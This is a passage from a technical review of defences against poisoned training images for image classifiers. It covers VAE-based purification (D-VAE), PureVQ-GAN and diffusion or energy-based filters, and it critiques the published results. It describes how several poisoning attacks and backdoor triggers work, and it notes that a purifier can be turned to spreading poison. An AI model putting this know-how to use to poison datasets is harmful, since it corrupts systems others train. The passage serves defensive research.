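w_s and w_c are the weights on the planted and useful features, v_s is the value of the planted feature in the test image, and m_s is the midpoint between that feature's averages in the two classes. Yu and colleagues call this a hyperplane shift, where a hyperplane is a flat boundary in any number of dimensions.

Suppose the useful feature averages −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Its weight is 2 / 1 = 2. The planted feature averages −0.1 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its weight is 0.2 / 0.0004 = 500. If a clean test image lies 0.01 from the planted feature's midpoint, the boundary moves by 500 × 0.01 / 2 = 2.5. The boundary is then well past the average of one class, so most images of that class land on the wrong side. A small planted feature can move the boundary this far because it varies so little within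 each class.

There is good evidence that real perturbations are easy to separate by class. The team that devised LSP, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, took the perturbations from several earlier attacks, without the pictures, and labelled each with the class of its image. A linear model fitted these labels with between 91.5% and 100% accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures the same kind of model managed only 49.9%. (There are other accounts of why the attacks work: Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, analyse them in terms of mutual information.)

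The theory then connects this separation to the KL term. Let r be half the distance between a feature's class averages, divided by its standard deviation within a class. In the example, r is 1 for the useful feature and 5 for the planted one. If we pool the two classes and rescale the feature to mean 0 and variance 1, its distribution is a mixture of two normal curves centred at ±r/√(1 + r²), each with a standard deviation of 1/√(1 + r²). Yu and colleagues prove that its divergence from a standard normal distribution satisfies

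½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 ≤ KL ≤ ½ ln(1 + r²)

Among all distributions with variance 1, the normal has the highest entropy. For a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the KL divergence equals the amount by which the feature's entropy falls short of that maximum. If we knew the class, only one of the two narrow curves would remain, and the shortfall would be ½ ln(1 + r²). Not knowing the class adds back entropy equal to the mutual information between the feature and the class, which is at most ln 2 nats because there are only two classes.

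| r | Centres of the two curves | Standard deviation of each | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) | Actual KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.71 | 0.71 | −0.35 | 0.35 | about 0.01 |
| 5 | ±0.98 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.63 | about 0.94 |

At r = 1 the two curves overlap so much that they form a single hump, which is almost normal already. At r = 5 they are two narrow peaks with a gap between them.

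Yu and colleagues then model the encoder as working in two steps: it finds a lossless version of each feature, then reshapes any feature whose divergence exceeds some limit. Features with a small r pass through unchanged, but those with a large r have to move closer to a normal distribution, which lowers their r and makes them less useful for telling the classes apart. The error grows as r rises further above the cutoff, so strong perturbations, which have the largest r, should be distorted most.

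This step needs the divergence to grow with r, which is also part of the theorem. The two bounds alone don't establish this, because the true value could fall for a while even as both bounds rose. One way to show it is to code the class as −1 or 1 and guess it from the feature. The slope of the divergence with respect to r² is half the difference between the mean squared error of the best linear guess and that of the best guess of any kind, and this difference is never negative.

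### Problems with the explanation

The lower bound is negative until r exceeds √3 (about 1.73), so it gives no information below that point, because a KL divergence can't be negative. The exact values don't help the theory much either. A feature with r = 1 has a divergence of only 0.01 nats, yet a classifier can still identify the class from it 84% of the time. Reducing a feature from r = 5 to r = 3 would require limiting its divergence to about 0.46 nats, and at r = 3 a classifier could still identify the class 99.9% of the time. If a target of 1.0 applied to each feature separately, the planted feature with r = 5 would pass through unchanged.

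The encoder can also get around the limit because it is a nonlinear network, while the theorem only allows it to shift and rescale a feature. *Deep Learning With DAGs* (2024) describes invertible functions that turn a single variable with any distribution into one with a standard normal distribution. Such functions are the basis of normalizing flows, which Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues review in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019).

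For the feature with r = 5, a function of this kind closes the empty gap between the peaks and spreads each peak over half of the normal curve. Nearly all images of one class then have negative values, and nearly all images of the other have positive ones. The divergence is zero, and no information is lost because the function is invertible. Yu and colleagues measure the error from reshaping by the squared difference between the old and new density curves, which can be large even when the encoder could recover every original value exactly.

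The VAE's random draws do limit this trick, because noise can push a value near zero across to the wrong side. But the theorem leaves out the cost of resisting that noise. The KL term in a VAE's loss, averaged over images, has two parts:

average KL = I(X;Z) + KL(pooled code ‖ standard normal)

The KL term in a VAE's loss is the sum of the mutual information I(X;Z) between image and code and the KL divergence of the pooled code from the prior. The pooled code is the distribution of the draws for all images together. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (2026) calls this the standard decomposition and credits it to Hoffman and Johnson, and *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives it in full. The theorem concerns only the second term. In the theory, a lossless feature with a nearly normal distribution therefore incurs almost no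 penalty, but in a real VAE an exact copy of a continuous feature would make the mutual information infinite.

Some strong perturbations also take little information to encode. If every image in a class has the same pattern, the code only needs to identify the class, which takes at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats per image for ten classes. The decoder can learn the ten patterns and add the right one. Yu and colleagues similarly calculate that a perturbation has low entropy within a class when it varies little there, and infer that a code of limited capacity can largely reproduce it. They build the next stage of their method on this property. The property doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, but it means that a large r can make a perturbation easier to store as well as harder to fit to a normal distribution.

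The theorem would apply equally to features that the defender wants, because the formula does not depend on whether an attacker planted them. If some colour or shape separated two classes of photographs with r = 5, the VAE should suppress it too. The photographs in CIFAR-10 may avoid this effect because few simple features separate their classes so cleanly, as the linear model's 49.9% suggests. That might not hold for other data, such as scanned forms where a single printed word determines the class.

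The results for different attacks don't follow r very well either. LSP and OPS did the most damage at the looser setting, though they should be the easiest to suppress. Both use the same perturbation throughout a class, so the perturbation hardly varies within each class and r is enormous. Accuracy was about 91% against both TAP and SEP, which the team expected to have higher entropy within each class. Variation in the pictures themselves doesn't explain the result for LSP. If it made the true r much lower by adding variation to whatever feature contains the perturbation, it would also reduce the classifier's weight on that feature. The first theorem would then make LSP a weak attack, but LSP lowers accuracy to 13%.

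The distribution of the perturbation's energy fits these results better, in line with water-filling. An EM perturbation with a squared norm of 2.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, adds only about 0.0007 to the squared error of each. OPS concentrates its change in the three colour values of one pixel, so each value can have an error hundreds of times larger. LSP has a smaller norm than EM, about 1.0, but its smooth blocks resemble the broad areas of light and colour that an encoder keeps first. Yu and colleagues also cite the smooth blocks and the single extreme pixel to explain why a moderate KL target doesn't remove these attacks.

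### Results that hold without the theorem

The experimental results hold whether or not this theory is right. They show that a rate-constrained VAE, trained only on poisoned, unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, can remove enough of three different perturbations for a classifier to learn from what is left. The defender has to choose the KL target for each dataset, because a target that is too high keeps the poison and one that is too low removes too much of the image. The VAE's advantage over JPEG at equal PSNR is also a measured result, whatever its cause.

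These tests don't show that a VAE will preferentially remove every effective perturbation. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* and the other attacks tested came out before this defence, so their designers couldn't have planned for it. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) introduces an attack called FUSE and tests it against the defence's full two-stage system, which should be harder to get past than a plain VAE. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.2% with FUSE, compared with about 91% with either EM or LSP. As the title indicates, FUSE spans the whole range from broad shading to fine texture. A filter that removes only the fine texture would leave the rest of the perturbation in the image, and the encoder can't discard the broad shading without losing much of the photograph.

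## Separating the perturbation from the image in two stages

With a plain VAE, the defender has to choose between blurry images and leftover poison. Yu and colleagues eased this trade-off with the disentangle variational autoencoder (D-VAE), which uses the residual, the difference between an image and its reconstruction. When the bottleneck is tight, the residual contains most of the perturbation, mixed with fine detail from the photograph. D-VAE uses a network to predict the perturbation's part of the residual, so the defender can subtract that part from the original image and keep the detail.

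### A second decoder for the residual

D-VAE keeps the encoder and decoder of the rate-constrained VAE, and adds a second decoder and a learned vector for each class. The second decoder receives the sum of the image's code and the vector for its class, and outputs p̂, an estimate of the perturbation. If x is the poisoned image and x̂ is the first decoder's reconstruction, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖(x − x̂) − p̂‖² + λ × max(KL, KL target)

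The first and last terms are the plain VAE's loss. The middle term trains the second decoder to predict the residual. Training uses no clean images or true perturbations, and the loss does not distinguish poison from lost photographic detail.

The estimate is still closer to the poison because of averaging. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average residual of all the images that the second decoder can't distinguish. If its only input were the class, it would predict the class's average residual. Suppose every image in a class contains the same pattern, which shifts each value by 8/255, or about 0.031, and the lost detail varies independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.05. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so averaging reduces the detail to about 0.05/√5,000 ≈ 0.0007, while the pattern stays at 0.031 and can be stored in one vector per class.

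Most attacks give each image its own perturbation, so the class average captures only part of it. This is why the second decoder also receives the image's code. That code is small, but it may be enough if the perturbations within a class have low entropy. For D independent, normally distributed features, Yu and colleagues give this entropy as

D/2 × (1 + ln 2π) + Σ ln σ

where σ is each feature's standard deviation within the class. Halving every σ removes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per feature. A faint perturbation needs a small σ to be effective, like the planted feature in the earlier two-class example. The team names two exceptions among the eight attacks it tested, TAP and SEP. Both use adversarial examples, which can change a network's features a great deal with very small changes to the pixels.

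To check what the second decoder had learned, the team added its estimates for the other six attacks to clean CIFAR-10 images and trained new classifiers on the resulting images. Their clean accuracy was between 9.6% and 28.6%, so the separated perturbations still work as poison. The same classifiers correctly labelled 91% to 100% of the originally poisoned images, so they had learned to rely on much the same signal. This is good evidence that D-VAE isolates the part of the image that corrupts training.

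It also means that D-VAE can spread poison. After training on a poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, it produced perturbations for the other 99%. A classifier trained on the whole set then reached only 10% clean accuracy with EM and 16% with LSP.

### The algorithm

The full procedure has two stages, each with its own D-VAE:

1. Train a D-VAE on the poisoned images with a KL target of 1.0.
2. Subtract its estimated perturbation from each image.
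3. Train a new D-VAE from scratch on these images, with a KL target of 3.0.
4. Subtract its estimates too.
5. Pass the images through the second D-VAE once more, and keep the first decoder's reconstructions.

The defender then trains a classifier on the reconstructions and the original labels.

The low target in the first stage makes the reconstructions poor, which pushes most of the perturbation into the residual, where the second decoder can learn it. The defender throws these reconstructions away, so their blur never reaches the final data. The second stage can use a higher target because the first has already removed some of the poison.

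### Choosing the targets

The effect of a KL target depends on the encoder and image size, so Yu and colleagues try several targets until the first-stage reconstructions have a PSNR of 20 to 22 dB relative to the input and the second-stage reconstructions have 28 to 30 dB. The defender can measure both PSNRs without any clean images.

Choosing the second range does require a rough idea of the perturbation's strength, since the range lies just below the 30 dB or so of a typical poisoned image relative to its clean original. If an attacker doubled the noise limit to 16/255, the poisoned images could be as low as 24 dB, and a reconstruction at 28 dB would be too close to its input to have removed all the noise.

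In practice the requirement seems fairly loose. The team doubled the noise limit for four attacks and quadrupled the norm of LSP, but kept the same KL targets. Mean accuracy over the five attacks was 87.6%, down from 90.0% at the usual strength. Against the stronger LSP, D-VAE reached 86.4%, while the best of three simple compression methods reached 41.4%. With the usual perturbations, four other pairs of KL targets between 0.5 and 3.5 gave mean accuracies of 89.1% to 89.6%.

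### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Yu and colleagues compared D-VAE with three main competing methods: adversarial training with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, JPEG at quality 10 (very heavy compression), and AVATAR. AVATAR adds random noise to each image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise back into pictures. The hope is that the perturbation disappears along with the noise. AVATAR's diffusion model is trained on the clean version of the training set. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, call this unrealistic, since a defender who had those images wouldn't need the poisoned ones.

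| Defence | Mean accuracy, eight attacks (%) | Accuracy with no poison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.69 | 94.57 |
| Adversarial training | 74.68 | 85.17 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 82.64 | 85.47 |
| AVATAR | 84.67 | 89.61 |
| D-VAE | 90.01 | 93.29 |

D-VAE's results ranged from 86.4% against REM to 91.8% against AR, an attack whose noise links each pixel to its neighbours by a fixed rule. Adversarial training has a low mean because it reached only 9.5% against OPS; it averaged about 84% against the other seven attacks. It prepares a network for small changes across the whole image, whereas OPS makes one very large change to a single pixel.

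The right-hand column helps explain D-VAE's lead over JPEG. With JPEG, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on poisoned data than on clean data, and with D-VAE it was 3.3 points lower. Heavy JPEG compression therefore neutralises these attacks about as well as D-VAE does, but it damages the photographs much more.

Lighter compression leaves more of the poison. At quality 70, JPEG has about the same PSNR as D-VAE, 28 dB, but its mean accuracy was 56.42%, compared with 90.02% for D-VAE. The best JPEG setting also depends on the attack. Going from quality 10 to quality 30 raised accuracy from 85% to 89% against AR but cut it from 80% to 42% against LSP, so a defender who doesn't know the attack has to compress heavily to be safe. Greyscale conversion brought accuracy to 74% against LSP and only 22% against TAP. *ECLIPSE* attributes such differences to the scale of the patterns, with greyscale working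 against broad ones and JPEG against fine ones.

Other teams have had better results with moderate JPEG compression. At quality 30, Yu and colleagues measured 70.5% against EM and 66.8% against NTGA, an attack built with a mathematical approximation of neural-network training. Zhu and colleagues measured 86.3% and 81.5% at the same setting, and 88.2% on clean images. They trained their classifiers for 200 passes through the data, while Yu and colleagues used 60, which may explain some of the difference. If the higher figures are right, D-VAE still does better, but by less than the comparison at equal PSNR suggests. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) compared JPEG with adversarial training and three ways of randomly altering images during training, and found that JPEG restored learning the most.

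Adversarial training also requires a guess about the strength of the attack. Zhu and colleagues varied the size of the changes it allows for. Against REM, accuracy was 86.0% at 8/255 but only 39.5% at 4/255. On clean data, however, the smaller setting gave higher accuracy, 89.8% compared with 85.1%.

### More classes and larger images

Yu and colleagues tested seven of the eight attacks on CIFAR-100, changing only the method's second KL target, which they raised to 4.5. Mean accuracy was 9.3% without a defence, 51.3% with adversarial training, 57.0% with AVATAR and 66.2% with D-VAE. Choosing the best of JPEG, greyscale and reduced colour depth for each attack also gave 57.0%.

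On the 100-class ImageNet subset, at 224 × 224 pixels, D-VAE raised mean accuracy over four attacks from 4.7% to 75.0%. The paper gives means of 57.6% for adversarial training and 64.2% for the best simple compression, but these are unreliable. For two of the four attacks, REM and LSP, each baseline's accuracy matches its CIFAR-100 accuracy to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

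For the other two attacks, the gap between D-VAE and JPEG is small:

| Attack on the ImageNet subset | Adversarial training (%) | JPEG (%) | D-VAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 56.74 | 72.44 | 74.80 |
| TAP | 55.36 | 73.24 | 76.56 |

JPEG is much more competitive here than on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that it works on 8 × 8 pixel blocks. A block covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR image but only about a thousandth of these photographs, so rounding off the detail inside it does less harm to the picture. This matters for applying the method more widely, because the photographs people collect from the web are usually closer in size to ImageNet's than to CIFAR's.

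### Which step does the work

The team also ran D-VAE on CIFAR-10 with some steps removed. In the results below, the first column shows step 2 alone, with no second stage, the second shows both subtractions without the final reconstruction, and the third shows the second stage alone.

| Attack | One subtraction (%) | Two subtractions (%) | No first stage (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
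| NTGA | 12.78 | 13.87 | 78.62 | 89.21 |
| EM | 78.96 | 80.77 | 91.85 | 91.42 |
| TAP | 21.12 | 23.02 | 90.97 | 90.48 |
| REM | 25.44 | 23.84 | 82.06 | 86.38 |
| SEP | 4.83 | 5.29 | 90.76 | 90.74 |
| LSP | 93.47 | 93.58 | 66.76 | 91.20 |
| AR | 11.49 | 14.23 | 91.39 | 91.77 |
| OPS | 41.57 | 66.39 | 51.71 | 88.95 |
| Mean | 36.21 | 40.12 | 80.52 | 90.01 |

The final reconstruction contributes most. Without it, the mean is 40%, even after two subtractions. The first stage makes almost no difference against EM, TAP, SEP and AR, because a VAE at the looser target already removes enough of the noise.

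The first stage matters most for OPS and LSP, the two attacks that use one perturbation for a whole class. A rate limit tends to keep these perturbations, but they are the easiest for the second decoder to predict. For LSP, a single subtraction brings accuracy to 93.5%, close to the 94.6% of a classifier trained on clean data. The full method does slightly worse because its final reconstruction blurs the image.

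Subtraction alone is not enough for OPS. The estimated perturbation has an average norm of 1.77, compared with 1.27 for the true one, so the estimate must contain something besides the poison. Subtracting twice gives 66%, and the final reconstruction raises this to 89%.

Subtraction doesn't help with TAP and SEP, as the team's entropy argument predicts. D-VAE works against all eight attacks because the rate limit removes faint noise that varies from image to image, while the second decoder finds patterns that an entire class shares. To survive both, an attack would need a perturbation that stays in the image under the rate limit but is hard to predict from the class and a small code.

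Yu and colleagues also tested whether the random code of a plain VAE was necessary. They replaced the VAE with ordinary autoencoders and tightened the bottleneck by narrowing the layers. At the same PSNR, the autoencoders did about as well as the VAE against EM, but worse against REM and LSP.

### The cost to clean data and the computing time

D-VAE lowers accuracy even when there is no poison to remove:

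| Dataset | Trained on original clean images (%) | Trained on purified clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.57 | 93.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.61 | 70.72 |
| ImageNet subset | 80.52 | 76.78 |

People usually can't see these perturbations, so a cautious defender would purify data that may turn out to be clean. *ECLIPSE* therefore argues that papers should separately report how much accuracy is lost when clean data is purified. The loss on CIFAR-100 is substantial, at almost seven points. It may be larger there because many of the 100 classes look alike at 32 × 32 pixels, so a classifier depends more on the detail that the filter removes. JPEG compression at quality 10 still does far worse on that dataset, with 57.85% accuracy.

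On one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, purifying CIFAR-10 took about 25 minutes and training a classifier took another 16, while adversarial training took 229 minutes. The time saved grows if the defender trains several models, because the dataset only has to be purified once. On CIFAR-10, a larger ResNet and a DenseNet trained on the purified images each averaged about 90% accuracy, and MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, averaged 81%.

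The computation needed rises quickly with image size. For the ImageNet subset, the team cut D-VAE's training from 60 passes through the data to 20 to save computation. Each of the two stages also has to train a network on the whole dataset, and the largest dataset tested was a 100-class subset.

### Tests by other teams

Independent tests confirm that D-VAE removes much of the poison, but their results differ on how much. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran D-VAE five times against each of nine attacks and found an average accuracy of 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and 59.9% on CIFAR-100. The lowest CIFAR-10 accuracies were about 83%, against REM and TAP. The TAP result is seven points below the one Yu and colleagues reported.

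The ranking also changed, with AVATAR ahead of D-VAE on both datasets, averaging 89.2% and 63.3%. Yu and colleagues had found it more than five points behind on CIFAR-10, but they may have put it at a disadvantage by using another team's version, since its inventors had released no code. AVATAR still benefits from clean training images, which D-VAE doesn't need.

The same study shows how much a defender can gain from knowing the attack. Its method assumes the defender can run the poisoning tool on some unpoisoned images. It learns to reverse the change from these before-and-after pairs. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 92% with 500 pairs and 93.7% with 4,000, almost the same as the 94.0% of a classifier trained on the original data. Someone trying to remove the noise added by a public protection tool could obtain such pairs, but the victim of an unknown attacker could not.

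Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, got much lower figures for D-VAE on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | D-VAE, original paper (%) | D-VAE, 2026 test (%) | AVATAR, 2026 test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 91.42 | 75.44 | 82.15 |
| REM | 86.38 | 70.85 | 87.16 |
| LSP | 91.20 | 72.93 | 85.62 |

The reason for the gap is unclear. A second network, VGG19, gave between 74% and 78%, so the gap isn't specific to one classifier. The *BridgePure* results for the same three attacks, between 83% and 90%, are much closer to the original results, which makes the 2026 figures the outlier. Still, the 2026 figures suggest the method may be harder to reproduce than its tolerance to different KL targets implies.

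Zhu and colleagues provide some further evidence from attacks that weren't in the original tests. D-VAE reached between 88.6% and 91.5% against three of these attacks, and 84.9% against a new one that they introduced. But their results for clean data, EM, NTGA and REM match the original paper's to the second decimal place, as do all the D-VAE results for older attacks in *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization*, so both papers probably copied those figures rather than running the tests again.

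### Data without classes, and other kinds of poison

D-VAE needs a class label for every image, because the second decoder's learned vectors belong to classes. Without labels, as in most web crawls, the defender could still use the plain VAE, but would lose the part of the method that deals with LSP and OPS.

Yu and colleagues tested only unlearnable examples, not backdoors or targeted clean-label poisons. Most of their tests poisoned every image in the dataset, though they also used the first stage to detect poisoned images in partly poisoned data. Subtraction would probably help less against a rare backdoor trigger. If only 1% of a class's images contain the trigger, the average residual for the class contains it at no more than 1% of its strength, and subtracting that residual would leave the trigger almost intact. The second decoder could do better only if the image's code recorded whether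 the trigger was present. But the first decoder receives the same code, so it could then put the trigger back into the reconstruction.

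## Backdoor triggers and targeted poisons under other image purifiers

A backdoor or targeted poison may need only 1% of the images, which is probably too few for D-VAE's subtraction to help much. Clean accuracy looks normal whether or not a filter has removed the attack. Other purifiers limit the information each image can carry, and several teams have tried them on these attacks.

### A code chosen from a fixed list

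Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PureVQ-GAN*, replaced the VAE's noisy code with a set of choices from a fixed list. Their filter handles a CIFAR-10 image in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the image into an 8 × 8 grid, with 256 numbers at each position.
2. At each position, the filter swaps those numbers for the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of 512 entries of the same length.
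3. A decoder builds a new image from the 64 chosen entries.

Picking one entry out of 512 takes 9 bits, so the code holds at most 64 × 9 = 576 bits. The raw image has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, about 43 times as many. A faint perturbation often leaves every choice unchanged and so disappears completely. If it does change a choice, the decoder draws the new entry's detail instead of the attacker's.

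Training minimises squared error, plus terms that keep the encoder's outputs close to the codebook entries, plus a penalty from a discriminator, another network that learns to tell reconstructions from training images. The decoder can reduce squared error by averaging over uncertain details, which blurs the picture, and the discriminator penalises this blur.

This adds a third quantity to the trade between rate and distortion. Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, give the definition they use for a different filter:

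R(D, P) = lowest I(X; X̂) with average distortion ≤ D and d(inputs, outputs) ≤ P

X̂ is the reconstruction, and d measures how far the distribution of outputs is from the distribution of inputs. At a given distortion, more realistic outputs may require a higher rate.

Branch and colleagues argue that the discriminator also rejects poison, because 99% of the images it learns from are clean. It may not, because the other 1% contain the perturbation, and a perfect discriminator would accept it as an occasional feature of real training images. When they removed the discriminator, the images became blurry and clean accuracy fell, but the defence stayed strong, so most of the protection seems to come from the codebook.

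The team's description of the codebook as "a hard information bottleneck that attackers cannot bypass" is too strong. Recording whether a trigger is present takes only one bit, and the codebook allows 576 per image. The loss also doesn't penalize each bit used, so the encoder can use an entry for the trigger whenever that improves the reconstructions. Shrinking the codebook to 64 entries, or 384 bits per image, still brought attack success close to 0%, but 384 bits is also more than enough to record a trigger. The tests show only that the trained network didn't learn to do so.

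### Three attacks on CIFAR-10

The tests used three clean-label attacks, which add faint noise to images but leave their labels correct. Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope are targeted poisons. Narcissus is a backdoor whose trigger is a pattern spread over the whole image, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The comparison figures come from Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), whose *PureGen* filters use an energy-based model or a diffusion model. Each cell gives attack success and then clean accuracy, in per cent.

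| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.00 / 94.84 | 43.95 / 94.89 | 46.00 / 89.84 |
| JPEG, best setting for each attack | 0.00 / 90.00 | 1.78 / 92.94 | 0.00 / 90.40 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.00 / 91.70 | 1.70 / 91.83 | 0.00 / 90.40 |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0.00 / 90.93 | 1.64 / 90.99 | 0.00 / 91.53 |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.00 / 92.98 | 1.39 / 92.92 | 0.00 / 87.52 |
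| PureVQ-GAN | 0.00 / 92.80 | 1.64 / 94.61 | 0.00 / 91.43 |

JPEG stops these attacks about as well as any of the learned filters. Branch and colleagues' JPEG row mixes quality settings of 25, 75 and 50, but the full results of Bhat and colleagues show that quality 50 alone would have done just as well, so the result doesn't depend on choosing settings in hindsight. The compression does have to be strong enough, since at quality 85 Narcissus succeeded 5.8% of the time on average and 43% for the worst class.

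The small differences in the Narcissus column mean little, because a classifier with 94% accuracy puts some images in the attacker's class by accident and the results vary by about a percentage point between classes. The zeros are also imprecise. Bhat and colleagues ran Gradient Matching on 100 target pictures and Bullseye Polytope on 50. If Branch and colleagues did the same, zero successes would be compatible with true success rates of up to about 3% for Gradient Matching and 6% for Bullseye Polytope.

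PureVQ-GAN's advantage is in clean accuracy, which is 1.0 to 2.8 points higher than with JPEG at quality 50. The largest gap is hard to interpret because PureVQ-GAN's accuracy differs by 1.8 points between the Gradient Matching and Narcissus tests, while undefended accuracy and accuracy under each PureGen filter barely change between them. The lower of its two accuracies, 92.8%, fits better with the team's separate finding that accuracy levels off at around 92% as the filter grows.

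Branch and colleagues also recommend purifying test images, which could remove a trigger before the image reaches the classifier, but they don't state whether the reported tests did this. The share of poison used for Bullseye Polytope is unclear too. Branch and colleagues put it at 1% for every attack, while Bhat and colleagues give 10% for Bullseye Polytope in their results and 1% in their description of the data. In that test, an existing network was fine-tuned on a small set of images, so at most a few dozen were poisoned.

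### A reconstruction that is too good

Branch and colleagues report an average PSNR above 40 dB for their purified images and describe the reconstruction as nearly lossless. At 40 dB, values typically differ by about 2.5 brightness steps, while a perturbation that uses its full allowance shifts each value by 8. An output must move at least half that distance, or 4 steps, to end up closer to the clean image than to the poisoned one, so its PSNR relative to the poisoned image can be at most 36 dB. A filter that returned poisoned images at 40 dB would have left most of such a perturbation in place.

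The most likely explanation is that the average describes mainly clean images. The paper doesn't specify which images the team measured or what it compared them with. If the team averaged PSNR over the whole training set, the poisoned 1% would hardly affect the result, and the average couldn't be used to judge how much poison the filter removed.

Even for clean images, 40 dB is surprisingly high for 576 bits. *Vector Quantized Wasserstein Auto-Encoder* (2023) reports 26.1 dB for another quantised autoencoder with an 8 × 8 grid. Its codebook use was equivalent to choosing evenly among about 435 entries, which gives about 560 bits, close to PureVQ-GAN's limit. *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) reports a mean squared error of 0.00487 for a quantised autoencoder on CIFAR-10, which is 23 dB if pixel values run from 0 to 1 or 29 dB if they run from −1 to 1.

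Memorisation could account for some of the gap. The 576-bit limit applies only to the code, so the decoder could still store training images in its weights. PureVQ-GAN has 300 million parameters and purifies the same 50,000 images it was trained on. Those images take up about 154 megabytes uncompressed, far less than the weights, and 16 bits are enough to identify any one of them. A filter that relied on memorisation would reproduce the poison along with the picture. The low attack success suggests that PureVQ-GAN didn't do this for the poisoned images, but measuring PSNR separately on those images would show whether it did.

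### Limiting information with noise

Diffusion purifiers such as AVATAR instead restrict information by adding random noise to an image and then removing it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used this method on test images before others applied it to training sets.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A perturbation of ±8/255, or ±0.031, is then less than a third as large as the noise. The information that one noisy value carries about the perturbation is at most

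½ log₂(1 + 0.031² / 0.1²) ≈ 0.07 bits

Over an image's 3,072 values, this small amount adds up to as much as about 200 bits. If the perturbation is one fixed pattern, an observer who knows it needs only one bit to tell whether it is present. Although the noise hides the pattern at any single pixel, the observer can almost always detect it by multiplying the noisy image by the pattern, value by value, and adding up the products. The pattern's norm is 1.74, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, so images with and without the pattern differ by about 17 standard deviations, less whatever the variation among photographs hides.

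Wang and colleagues proved a related result in *ECLIPSE*, showing that the KL divergence between the distributions of poisoned and clean images never increases as noise accumulates. Enough noise makes the two distributions indistinguishable, but it also erases the differences between image classes, such as cats and dogs. The theorem doesn't establish that noise removes the poison before it removes those differences.

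The denoising network therefore has to do the removing, using what it has learned about ordinary images. A simple case shows how. If images vary along some component with variance v, both v and the noise are Gaussian, and the noise has variance σ², the best estimate of that component keeps a fraction

v / (v + σ²)

of any deviation from the average. With σ² = 0.01, the three components from the earlier water-filling example come out as follows:

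| Variance among ordinary images | Share of a perturbation that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 9% |

The network removes a deviation as noise if ordinary images seldom vary that way, and keeps it if they often do. Like a rate limit, it removes fine texture and keeps broad shading. Wang and colleagues observed this pattern when they added noise to eight kinds of perturbation, and the fine ones disappeared faster than the broad ones. A real diffusion model captures far more about images than three variances, so it can also remove patterns that are large but look unnatural.

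### PureGen

Bhat and colleagues built two filters on this principle. Their diffusion filter adds noise to an image in 75 steps and then reverses them. Under the most common noise schedule, 75 steps add noise of about 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale, close to the example above. They trained the network on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, which made it better at repairing images but unable to generate realistic ones from scratch.

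The second filter uses an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a number, its energy, which is low for images that resemble the training data. Poisoned images tend to have higher energy than clean ones. The filter repeats a small update 150 times:

new image = image − s × slope of the energy + √(2s) × random noise

Here s is the step size. The slope term makes the image more typical, and the noise gradually erases its original details. After enough steps nothing of the original would be left, not even its subject, so the number of steps plays the same role as the KL target in a VAE. The team found that at about 150 energy steps or 75 diffusion steps, a purified image became closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version.

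For the CIFAR-10 tests, the team trained both models on ImageNet photographs, so the defender doesn't need clean copies of the poisoned images. Purifying CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes with the energy-based model and 70 minutes with the diffusion model, while training a classifier took about an hour. Branch and colleagues say their single-pass filter is more than 50 times as fast as such step-by-step methods.

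These filters stop more attacks than JPEG outside CIFAR-10. On CINIC-10, a larger set with the same ten classes, Narcissus succeeded 62.1% of the time without a defence, 18.9% with JPEG, 7.7% with the energy-based model and 4.8% with diffusion. On Tiny ImageNet, Gradient Matching with 0.25% of the images poisoned succeeded 26% of the time without a defence, 10% with JPEG, 2% with the energy-based model and never with diffusion. But diffusion cut clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 65.2% to 50.5%, while the energy-based model kept it at 63.3%. JPEG was at some disadvantage in both tests, because the team reused the JPEG settings that worked best on CIFAR-10 and didn't try others.

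Attack strength matters more than the choice of filter. The stronger Narcissus attack has a perturbation limit of 16/255 instead of 8/255, and it poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 images instead of 1%, enough to cover the entire target class. The figures are average attack success in per cent. The last column shows results for a defense that alternates between the two PureGen models.

| Limit and share | No defence | JPEG, quality 25 | Energy-based | Diffusion | Alternating |
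|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 1% | 40.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 8/255, 10% | 96.3 | 17.0 | 52.5 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| 16/255, 1% | 83.6 | 11.9 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
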